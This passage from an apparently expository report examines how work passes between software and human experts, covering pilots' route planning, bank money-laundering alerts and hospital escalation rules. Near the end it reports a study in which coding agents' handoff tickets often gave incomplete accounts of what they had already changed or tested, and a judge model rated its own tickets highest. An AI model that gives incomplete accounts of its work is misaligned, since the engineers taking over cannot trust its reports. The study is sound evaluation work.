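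The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten made the choice the computer favoured. This means the same route for the flights from Portland and Cheyenne, and the same side of the storm for the other two.

| Flight | Quality of the computer's choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Best available | 6 | 9 | 10 |
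| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Debatable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The Cheyenne result is the one that matters for safety, but its percentages (10%, 30% and 40%) represent only one, three and four pilots. The difference between one and four pilots out of ten could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3 on an exact test). The Portland flight gives much firmer evidence that the tool changed pilots' choices. Nine of the ten pilots in each computer-assisted group took the computer's route, which turned south close to a storm. Only two of the pilots who sketched took that route, and six chose one that stayed farther from the storm. Both routes were acceptable, so the computer did no harm on that flight.

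Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version made pilots look at. Pilots who drew a route had to zoom in on the point where it turned past the storm and choose the next leg, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast were wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the complete route on a national map, where it seemed fine.

The software also prevented mistakes. On the Oakland flight, four of the pilots who sketched went south around the storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in that group hadn't looked at the wind map and didn't realise that the southern route had strong headwinds. On the Cheyenne flight, one pilot went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. An airline that removed the software to avoid its worst suggestion would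 lose these benefits on all its other flights.

### Why keeping a person in the loop was not enough

Designers who expect their software to be wrong sometimes often plan to "keep a person in the loop", meaning that someone who can reject a bad suggestion makes the final decision. All 30 pilots had that power. On the Cheyenne flight, the pilots who received automatic suggestions even did more checking than the others. Nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the pilots who sketched and three of those who could ask for a route.

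Several of these pilots looked at the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third and rejected it for that reason alone. They went back to the eastern route the computer had suggested without considering how the storms beside it might develop. The suggestion had become the default, so they examined the alternative more critically than the route they chose. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

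Making people do more of the work themselves is not a complete safeguard either. The pilot who chose the eastern route while sketching planned it one point at a time. He picked the first point on the map because it was farther from a storm, then chose the next one from there, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Like the pilot with the automatic suggestion, he said in the debriefing that the western route was better.

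Layton and colleagues therefore think that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation to help a designer. They suggest that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest that route. Crews and dispatchers could also check each other's plans. The researchers caution that people may fixate on the options the computer offers and miss a better one.

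They did not test these proposals. There is some evidence for a simpler one, which is to let people think first. The effect of a poor suggestion seemed weaker when people had explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer, according to Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, a paper about a military planning tool. The Swedish mammography trial in Section 4 used a similar order for part of its AI output, since radiologists read each image before turning on the marks. (Section 8 covers the wider evidence on automation bias.)

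Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan routes all day. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on both the pilot and dispatcher studies and concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people understand the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. This makes it harder to rely on expertise as protection, although a dispatcher who has used one tool for years might learn where it fails.

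The experiment also weakens the case for joint sign-off when both people start from the same suggestion. Suppose a dispatcher and a captain each choose the poor route as often as the pilots did. Both would choose it 1% of the time if they sketched their own routes first, but 16% of the time if they saw the automatic suggestion first, even if neither influenced the other. These figures are very rough because each group had ten pilots. Still, an airline that wants two independent checks should have one person assess the weather before seeing the computed route.

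### Permission and exception

Dispatchers also share decisions with the FAA's traffic managers, who prevent too many aircraft from converging on the same airspace or airport. In the 1990s, the FAA gave airlines more freedom to choose their routes. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) compared the old and new arrangements.

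Under management by permission, an airline proposes a route and a traffic manager has to approve it. Under management by exception, the airline chooses the route and the traffic manager intervenes only if there is a problem. The two differ most when the traffic manager does nothing, because the plan then goes ahead only under management by exception.

Requiring permission left control with the traffic managers, but it made the two sides talk, so dispatchers learned about traffic constraints and traffic managers learned what the airlines needed. Management by exception benefited the airlines significantly, but less than it could have, because dispatchers now made decisions without knowing enough about the traffic. Smith and colleagues recommended giving dispatchers the missing knowledge in other ways, including software for reviewing past operations, rather than returning to the permission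 requirement.

They also found cases where neither arrangement was enough, because airlines compete with one another. When bad weather reduces how many aircraft can land at an airport, somebody neutral has to set the limit. The FAA can do that and still let each airline choose which of its flights use its landing slots. A hospital could divide scarce specialist appointments in much the same way, by fixing each department's share and letting the department choose its patients.

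Management by exception also depends on someone noticing the exception. Smith and colleagues describe a case in which a flight crew and an air traffic controller agreed on a change that created a serious safety hazard, without consulting the dispatcher, who had the relevant data. Software could alert dispatchers to significant changes, but they might come to rely on it and miss problems its designers had not foreseen. The researchers were particularly concerned about cases in which the danger comes from a crew failing to act, because no change would set off an alert. Giving crews more weather data might help, but it might also make them less likely to call the dispatcher.

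The same distinction applies to AI systems. When a clinician reads every case that DERM proposes to discharge, the hospital is using management by permission. Letting DERM discharge patients autonomously goes further than management by exception, because no clinician is watching individual cases and ready to intervene. Clinicians then have fewer cases to read, but they also stop seeing the routine cases from which they could learn how the system behaves.

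### Flyways and the FAA's new software

Alaska Airlines uses AI in a form of management by permission. Its dispatchers once collected wind, weather and traffic information from many separate websites, and a company executive told Kwon that a dispatcher might have 19 browser tabs open. Flyways, an AI system made by Air Space Intelligence, puts the information on one screen. If Flyways finds an improvement while a dispatcher is planning a route, such as a small change that would save seven minutes, it sends an alert, and the dispatcher decides whether to use the suggestion.

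In a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, and the airline licensed the software from January 2021. The rate suggests that dispatchers were not approving suggestions automatically. They may have benefited from already working on the route when a suggestion arrived, unlike the pilots in the automatic group. But the rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right suggestions. To judge that, the airline would need to know how often they accepted poor ones, the measure used for the Cheyenne flight. The rate also comes from the first months of use, when dispatchers were still sceptical of the tool.

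When a dispatcher rejects a suggestion, Flyways prompts the dispatcher for a reason, and the company uses the answers to improve the software. The company filters out some of this data so that the software doesn't just learn to copy dispatchers' habits. This is sensible because a rejection records the dispatcher's opinion of a route, which may be wrong. Similarly, a rising acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions had improved, that the software had learned what dispatchers like, or that dispatchers had stopped checking.

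The savings are probably real, but the published figures are inconsistent. Alaska says Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year (Rose, 2026, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). Even at 10,000 hours, the fuel saved would be only 100 gallons per hour, far less than a jet airliner burns. The fuel figure looks more reliable because it roughly matches the 6,866 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the airline says it avoided in the first nine months of 2022.

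Air Space Intelligence's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told Kwon that Flyways needs no additional FAA oversight because people remain in the loop. Layton and colleagues' results give reason for caution about that argument. However, a Flyways route faces more checks than one in their experiment, where one pilot decided alone. The dispatcher and the captain must both accept it, and the FAA also reviews it. The remaining risk is greatest for errors that none of them would recognise from the information on their screens.

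The FAA is now buying software from the same company for its own traffic managers. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced the contract in June, and Rose puts its value at $875 million. One part, Flow Management Data and Services, will combine flight plans, schedules and aircraft positions for the FAA's national command centre. Managers there will use it to adjust schedules and routes when there is too much traffic. The other part, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), predicts conflicts days, weeks or months ahead so that the FAA and airlines can prevent them before aircraft leave. The FAA planned to begin using it in autumn 2026.

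FAA officials say SMART will help air traffic controllers, not replace them, but it could change how much dispatchers decide. If it gives airlines early warning of congestion, dispatchers will have some of the traffic knowledge they lacked under management by exception. If it mainly produces schedules and routes that airlines find hard to refuse, the FAA will make more of the decisions. Delta and United, like the FAA, work with Air Space Intelligence. If the company's airline and FAA products share a forecasting model, one bad forecast could mislead both the dispatcher who plans a route and the traffic manager who reviews it.

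## How do banks decide which alert becomes a report?

Nobody at a bank looks at most payments. Software checks them for signs of money laundering and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern, so its settings largely determine which payments a person sees. Staff then decide which alerts to report to the authorities, which in the United States means the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

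### One deposit, from alert to report

Suppose a landscaping company usually deposits about $2,000 in cash a week. Last week it made deposits of $9,600 and $9,300, and this Monday it deposits another $9,400. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one day, however innocent they look. Splitting up cash to avoid that report is a crime called structuring.

The bank's software runs a set of scenarios, each describing a pattern worth checking. One raises an alert after three cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 within ten days, and Monday's deposit is the third. An analyst looks at the alert first and could close it within minutes if the account showed the same rise every spring. Here nothing explains the deposits, so the analyst escalates the alert to an investigator. The investigator studies the account's history, asks the branch what it knows about the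 company and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

FinCEN (2025) and four other regulators explained the legal test in an FAQ. A bank must file a report if the transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for example, the customer designed them to avoid the cash report. The three deposits come to $28,300, but deposits just under $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require a report. The scenario can't detect the customer's purpose, so the investigator needs some sign of it, such as a teller's note that the owner asked how to avoid the paperwork.

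The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect at that point, it can delay filing by up to 30 more days to identify one. The investigator can question the company during this time. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask customers where money came from, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists.

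In 2011, an analyst at U.S. Bank closed an alert without getting answers to questions about the customer. The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in 2018, describes the case. The bank's software had flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal payday lending business. The analyst sent the branch a list of questions. On the day the answers were due, a branch employee replied that he was hesitant to contact such a valuable customer. The analyst sent the questions to another division and then, with the 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert without waiting for a reply. The bank did not file a report on Tucker until November 2013, after prosecutors had subpoenaed it.

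The analyst had a deadline but apparently no good option for a case with unanswered questions, so the alert was closed as if someone had explained the withdrawals. A better rule would send such a case to someone senior enough to insist on an answer. The airline rules in Section 5 include a similar provision for when a captain is out of contact.

### Nobody tells the bank whether it was right

Unlike a dermatologist, who can check a suspicion with a biopsy, a bank seldom learns whether its suspicion was correct, because law enforcement investigators may use a report years later, or never, and usually don't tell the bank. The bank learns even less about alerts it closes. If the landscaping company was laundering money and the analyst closed the alert, the bank would probably never find out.

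Banks therefore measure their alerts by the SAR rate, the share that lead to a report. It works like the positive predictive value in Section 1, but with the investigator's opinion in place of the diagnosis. A rising SAR rate could mean better software or more cautious investigators. Investigators have good reason to be cautious, because an unnecessary report takes only a few hours of work, while a missing one can do the bank far more harm. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) notes that authorities have penalised numerous banks over the past two decades for filing late or not at all, although many people in the industry doubt that the reports are worth the effort.

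Records of closed alerts also contain little detail. FinCEN and the other regulators do not require a bank to document a decision not to file a report, and if a bank chooses to, they expect a short statement to be enough in most cases. But the manual for US bank examiners includes a check that banks have procedures for documenting these decisions. A bank that plans to train a model on its past decisions should record its reasons anyway. Otherwise, the model cannot distinguish an alert for which an investigator found an explanation from one that an analyst closed because time was running out.

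### Testing on both sides of the line

A bank can test its alert threshold without knowing which customers are criminals. It asks investigators to review a sample of alerts just above the threshold and a sample of cases just below it, then compares how often each sample leads to a report. For example, if a scenario scores accounts from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70, investigators review some accounts that scored 70 or slightly higher and some that scored slightly lower. Abrigo, which sells compliance software, calls this above-the-line and below-the-line testing in *Understanding the New SAR FAQs*.

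| Score | Cases a month | Cases sampled | Reports filed | SAR rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–74 (just above) | 200 | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| 65–69 (just below) | 300 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The rates are nearly the same, so the line at 70 does not separate reportable activity from the rest. If the sample is typical, the bank misses about 60 reports a month in the band just below. With only 50 cases sampled, the true number could plausibly be from about 34 to 99. Lowering the line to 65 would add 300 alerts. At two hours each, reviewing them would take 600 hours, or ten hours per report found.

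If the investigators had instead filed one report from each sample, the bank might reasonably raise the line. The SAR rate that makes a review worthwhile depends on the costs discussed in Section 3. The test doesn't determine that rate, and it covers only cases near the line, in scenarios the bank already runs.

### U.S. Bank and the tests it stopped

U.S. Bank ran these tests for years and ignored the results. Its software, SearchSpace, scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of one for every transaction above a chosen score. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also ran 22 scenarios and capped alerts from the six that produced the most. In June 2013, the report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates,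 and staff reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

The caps matched the bank's staffing. For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and it had only 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. In a December 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer wrote that the staff was "stretched dangerously thin". The officer also reported that investigators had tested 47 cases less than 10% outside the alert threshold and filed SARs on 17 of them, which is 36%, not the 26% given in the memo.

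Later results were worse, and in November 2011 the employee in charge of the tests reported SAR rates of 30% to 80% over the past year for the four scenarios tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an average of 50%. Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts, and in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. The reason given in the official minutes was that most customers below the threshold would eventually rise above it anyway. The employee who came up with this reason admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so.

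A new officer ordered an end to the fixed quota in 2012. The bank replaced it with a score threshold that was based on risk on paper but was chosen to reproduce the old limit, and the monthly total stayed between 380 and 610. An auditor who checked only that the bank had a threshold would have missed the problem, so auditors have reason to ask how a threshold was chosen.

A rule against repeat alerts did further damage. Once an account had set off an alert in one of the scenarios, it could not set off another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. According to FinCEN, a review of just three scenarios found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. Banks have good reason to avoid investigating the same activity twice, but a safer rule would suppress an alert only when the new activity resembles what an investigator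 has already explained.

The bank later reanalysed the six months before it fixed each of these practices. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more SARs, on transactions worth about $719 million. The SAR rate was about 9%, far below the 30% to 80% in the tests. The tests had sampled cases just below the thresholds in four productive scenarios, while the later review included cases further below them and transactions the bank had never monitored. A high SAR rate just below a threshold is therefore a good reason to lower it a little and test again, but a poor guide to what the bank would find if it removed the threshold.

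U.S. Bank ranked its cases, as Section 3 recommends when reviewers are scarce, but it didn't hire enough investigators when its tests showed how much it was missing. The extra alerts came to about 800 for each of its roughly 30 investigators, more than they could have handled. The examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, warns against tailoring the number of alerts "solely to meet existing staffing levels". By 2018 the bank employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

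U.S. Bank and its parent company paid $613 million in penalties, according to Paul Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* lists $453 million in forfeiture, $75 million to the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and $70 million to FinCEN. The remaining $15 million went to the Federal Reserve. The penalties were so large partly because of the caps and partly because bank officials had hidden them from the OCC, whose examiner had repeatedly warned against limiting monitoring to what the staff could handle.

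### TD Bank and the payments nobody monitored

Below-threshold tests work only on transactions that the software monitors. TD Bank excluded from monitoring all domestic automated clearing house transfers (the electronic payments that Americans use for wages and bills), most cheques and several other types of transaction. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

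Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees. That figure covers only the networks investigators found, so the bank may have missed more. A 2024 NYU commentary on the case quotes the department's finding that the bank postponed and cancelled necessary projects under a "flat cost paradigm", and that its monitoring stayed "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022.

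TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay the Justice Department $1.8 billion. Penalties from other regulators brought the total to about $3 billion, and the settlement also limited the bank's growth, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*.

U.S. Bank had a similar but smaller gap. It let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches, but the SearchSpace software didn't monitor these transfers. Branch employees filled out forms when a transfer looked suspicious, but the bank had assigned nobody to act on the forms, and the anti-money-laundering department didn't begin investigating them until June 2013.

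Random sampling would be a poor way to find gaps in monitoring. If one unmonitored payment in 10,000 were suspicious, a sample of 1,000 would contain no suspicious payments about 90% of the time. A bank will learn more by listing every product and payment type, the scenarios that cover each one, and a named person responsible for each exclusion. An organisation that uses AI to sort cases needs the same kind of list, because a case that never enters the system gets no score, so a review of cases below the threshold would miss it.

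### What machine learning can and can't fix

Vendors often quote false-positive rates above 90% for conventional monitoring. In U.S. Bank's later review, about 91% of the extra alerts did not lead to a report, which is consistent with those rates. But that 91% is the share that investigators chose not to report, which may differ from the share that were innocent. Several alerts can also contribute to a single SAR, which makes the alerts look less productive than they were.

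Banks hope to use machine learning to put the most promising alerts first, or to close the least promising ones without human review. When Google Cloud launched its anti-money-laundering product in 2023, it claimed that HSBC had found two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, and neither figure measures how much suspicious activity the new system missed.

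Research with less commercial interest supports a more modest claim. Martin Jullum and others at the Norwegian Computing Center trained a model on records from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and reported in 2020 that it performed better than the bank's existing approach. They also found that a model can do worse if its training data leaves out ordinary transactions or the alerts that investigators closed. However, the model learned to predict which cases the bank would report, so it would also miss any kind of laundering that investigators had consistently overlooked.

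Automatic closure therefore needs its own version of below-threshold testing. Suppose a model closes 6,000 of 10,000 alerts a month, and investigators review a random 300 of the closed ones and find nothing to report. The true SAR rate among the closed alerts could still be as high as 1%, or 60 missed reports a month. Detecting a rate that low takes more reviews, and Deng's simulations in Section 3 showed how much of the saved labour such audits can use up.

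### Assigning alerts to a team of analysts

A bank also has to decide which analyst gets each alert. The closest research is about fraud rather than money laundering, partly because banks usually do find out about fraud. *FiFAR* (2023) introduced a public dataset of synthetic bank-account fraud cases, with decisions by 50 simulated analysts who differ in their biases and in which features of a case affect their judgement. It also tested deferral methods in 300 scenarios.

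*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposed DeCCaF, a method for this setting. Most of the methods in Section 2 for several experts require every expert's decision on every training case, which no bank has, because normally one analyst reviews each alert. DeCCaF requires only that analyst's decision. It estimates how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given case, and it weights missed frauds and false alarms differently. It then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected weighted total of mistakes without giving any analyst more cases than they can handle.

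A small example shows why it helps to assign cases together. Two analysts each have time for one alert, and the table gives the expected cost of mistakes for each pairing of analyst and alert.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 10 | 20 |
| Second alert | 15 | 60 |

If the system assigns the first alert as soon as it arrives, it chooses analyst A, who is better than analyst B at both alerts. B then gets the second alert, and the total cost is 70. Assigning both alerts together gives the first to B and the second to A, which lowers the total to 35 because A's advantage matters much more on the second alert.

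With simulated teams of nine analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. That would be a useful saving for a bank with a large fraud team, especially since it requires no extra staff. But the simulated analysts' mistakes follow a formula that a model can learn. Real analysts get tired, consult colleagues and hurry to meet targets, and they may phone the customer and learn something that isn't in the data.

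Fraudsters can also change their tactics once they learn what gets through. If the system measures workload in cases instead of hours, a single long investigation can disrupt the day's plan. A convincing test of the method would have to randomise some assignments, because past records show only how the analyst who got each case decided it. A bank could more cheaply compare the method's proposed assignments with past results, but that would be weaker evidence.

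DeCCaF is also hard to apply to money laundering because it requires knowing which decisions were mistakes, and banks seldom know this. If it used filed reports as the correct answers, it would favour the analysts who most often followed the bank's usual practice.

### The rules on automation in 2026

In April 2026, the main US bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance covers statistical models but excludes simple deterministic rules, and it leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). It would normally cover a model that ranks alerts, but probably not the scenario that flagged the landscaping company or a language-model agent that reads and closes alerts. Banks face no supervisory criticism for departing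 from the guidance. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

None of this changes the duty to report. If an agent closes an alert when the bank has reason to suspect the customer, the bank has still failed to file a report. Neither the OCC's bulletin nor the 2025 answers on SARs set conditions for closing an alert without a person, so a bank has to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

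In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed another change that would give banks more freedom over where they put their staff. Banks would direct more resources to higher-risk customers and activities and fewer to lower-risk ones. Once a bank had properly established a compliance programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. Using AI effectively would also count as one way to demonstrate that a programme is effective, as Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* explains. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and both rules were still proposals in late October.

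The proposal acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. This is sensible, because a threshold that never missed anything would have to flag almost everything. Accepting this limit also makes below-threshold tests more valuable, since a bank that moves investigators away from low-risk customers needs evidence that those customers are low-risk. But a bank may hesitate to run tests that could later show regulators what it knew, as U.S. Bank's records did. Regulators could encourage testing by being much more lenient with a bank that finds and fixes a gap than with one that stops looking.

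British guidance covers simple rules more fully. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority has expected the larger banks within its scope to consider applying parts of their model controls to complex rule-based systems that materially affect business decisions. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to use AI for decisions but requires meaningful human involvement in some of them, including accepting or refusing a customer and changing how closely the bank checks one. The regulation does not list closing an alert, although that may be the decision banks most want to automate.

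## What do organisations specify that learned deferral leaves out?

Hospitals, airlines and banks write down who can call for help, how soon it must arrive and who is responsible for the decision. The learned methods in Section 2 determine only which cases go to an expert. The table compares those methods with the rules from the last three sections. "Pulling a case back" means an expert takes over a case the rule had not sent to one.

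| | Hospital ward | Airline | Bank | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger an escalation | The score, or a worried nurse | Captain or dispatcher | Monitoring software or branch staff | The model |
| What the threshold measures | How abnormal the vital signs are | Whether the flight can operate safely, with fixed limits for fuel and weather | How suspicious the activity looks | Whether the expert is likelier than the model to be right, after costs |
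| Can the expert pull a case back? | Yes, concern overrides a low score | Yes, either person can object before departure | Only if staff notice the case or sample it | No |
| Time limit | 60 minutes at a score of 5–6, 30 minutes at 7 or more | Agreement before departure | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | None |
| If nobody answers | At 7 or more, a senior review if the patient does not improve | The dispatcher can act alone if the captain is out of contact | The bank must still file on time | Not covered |
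| Who is accountable | The clinician who decides, with reasons for not acting on record | Captain and dispatcher jointly | The bank | Not covered |
| How misses come to light | Reviews of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care | Accident investigations | Below-threshold tests, examiners, prosecutors | Only if someone checks the cases the model kept |

The last column describes the basic methods. Some of the systems in Section 3 also adjust the threshold as the queue grows, but they still assume that an expert eventually answers.

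### Who can start an escalation

If the model alone can start an escalation, a case it wrongly keeps has no other way to reach an expert. On many wards, a nurse can call a rapid response team, a small group of critical care staff who come to the bedside, on the basis of worry alone. *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* covers 3,841 patients who moved to intensive care or a step-down unit after a call to such a team. Staff worry was one of the reasons for 64.2% of the calls and the only reason for 22.2%. A rule that used only vital signs might have missed more than a fifth of these patients, or caught them later. The study left out patients who stayed on the ward, so it can't show how often worried staff called unnecessarily.

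In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) examined 687 urgent reviews on evenings and weekends in a Nottingham respiratory unit. In 101 of them, the patient's score was below 5, the usual threshold. Reviews at a score of exactly 5 changed the patient's treatment 38% of the time, less often than reviews at higher or lower scores. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses who call about a low score are really concerned, while those who call at 5 are often just following the protocol.

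An organisation could add the same route to a learned system by letting anyone who sees a case send it to an expert. It should also state who may do so. Of the 23 studies of European hospitals in *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?*, ten did not report who could activate the rapid response team, and only four reported that all staff could.

### When nobody answers

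*Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* describes a new team at a Nigerian teaching hospital. Staff called the team 95 times in seven months, and nobody came for 11 of those calls. The absent clinicians said they were busy with other duties.

Unanswered escalations can lower the confidence threshold below which a system should escalate. Suppose a mistake costs 400, a review costs 20 and the expert is right 95% of the time. The formula in Section 3 then gives a threshold of 0.90. If 11.6% of escalated cases get no answer, as in Nigeria, and each of those is as costly as a mistake, the best threshold falls to about 0.80. The system would then decide some cases itself despite an almost one-in-five chance of being wrong. If the model's own answer is used when no expert responds, the threshold stays at 0.90. An organisation therefore has to decide what happens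 to unanswered cases before it can work out which cases to escalate.

Some protocols that developers proposed for AI agents in 2026 deal with this. In an example from *A2H* (2026), an agent repairing a crashed service looks up the responsible engineer in a registry and asks which of two files to change. It then suspends itself until the engineer approves a restart of the production system. Suspension is a good default when waiting does little harm, but not when, for example, a patient is getting worse.

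*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, attaches a deadline and a default to short questions that come up during a task. It also records an abstention separately from a timeout. An expert who abstains has looked at the case and thinks someone else should have it, while an expert who doesn't respond may only need a reminder.

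CHAP also provides accountability, which learned deferral lacks. The loss function in Section 2 adds the expert's mistakes and the model's into one total, which is useful for training but doesn't show a patient or a regulator who was responsible. CHAP records the agent's draft, the reviewer's changes and the reasons for them, and can require a signature. But as Shahid and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prevent a person from approving a draft without reading it. Some cases also never reach a reviewer, so an organisation still has to name someone who is responsible for the cases the AI decides alone.

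### What learned rules do better

At a NEWS2 score of 6, a clinician comes within an hour, whether or not they will handle the case better than the nurse who called. Learned deferral instead decides each handoff by estimating whether the recipient will handle the case better.

Experienced nurses already make this comparison informally. In *Critical Points of Risk*, an interview study of nurses who use NEWS, senior nurses described telling the critical care outreach team to "stand down" before it reached the ward. One asked what the team could do that the ward's own nurses couldn't. In the terms of Section 1, the nurse was estimating that *e* was no higher than *m*. The nurse may well have been right, since the patient was already on antibiotics and oxygen. But a nurse who overrates the ward's abilities will keep patients the team should see, and nobody compares these estimates with what happened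 afterwards, as a learned method does when it has records of how both parties decide.

Those records are hard to get on a ward, because once the team has taken over, nobody learns how the nurse would have managed. A hospital could therefore use the written rule to guarantee that somebody sees the patient, and use a learned model to choose which clinician goes or to add escalations the rule would miss. A badly trained model might then send the wrong clinician but couldn't cancel the visit.

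### What has to travel with the case

Whoever receives the case needs to know what has already happened, how urgent it is and what to do next. The best-studied format is I-PASS, which resident doctors use at the end of a shift. The letters stand for five items, shown here for the man with the chest infection in Section 4:

- Illness severity: he is unstable, with a score of 9.
- Patient summary: he has a chest infection and became confused at 7 pm.
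- Action list: give antibiotics by 8 pm.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans: if he needs more oxygen, call critical care.
- Synthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes how Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months training residents, then measured again at the same time of year. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

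| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Preventable harm fell by about one event for every 70 admissions. Once the residents had learned the format, spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no control group, so something else that changed over the same period could have reduced errors. That is less likely because harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, and the doctors who classified each incident didn't know whether it came from before or after the training, though the nurses who collected the incidents did. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, while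 medication errors, the largest group, did not fall significantly. This pattern makes sense if a good handoff mainly helps the next doctor understand the patient.

The programme combined the format with workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so Starmer and colleagues could not tell which parts mattered. A hospital that only adds five boxes to a form may not get the same result. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that written handoffs between orthopaedic surgeons were still better 18 months later, but found no significant change in readmissions or complications. Readmissions and complications are cruder measures than the errors Starmer and colleagues counted, and most of them probably have little to do with handoffs.

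### Handoffs from AI agents

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a similar package for an AI agent that needs help. The package contains the original task word for word, a summary of progress and failed attempts, the reason for escalating and the supporting evidence, the saved state of the work, and next steps that the agent labels as suggestions. The saved state is an advantage over a human handoff, because the agent can continue from the same point once it has an answer. But the package has no equivalent of illness severity, which helps a busy expert decide what to read first, and no check that the expert has understood.

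Commercial products have the same gap. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examines how customer service agents from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce hand a conversation to a person. The agents send the history or a summary, but none of the documentation describes checking that the recipient has understood it. A full readback would be excessive for a refund request, but for a treatment decision the system could ask the expert to state the main problem before it hands over the case.

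Agents also leave out information when they hand over work. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged 3,149 tickets that coding agents wrote when a fault outside their control blocked their work. Nearly all the tickets fully described the fault, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. The judge rated 74.1% of the tickets sufficient for the recipient to act on immediately. It was also one of the eight models that wrote tickets, and it rated its own highest, though their authorship was hidden from it. Engineers who had to finish the work might have rated the tickets differently.

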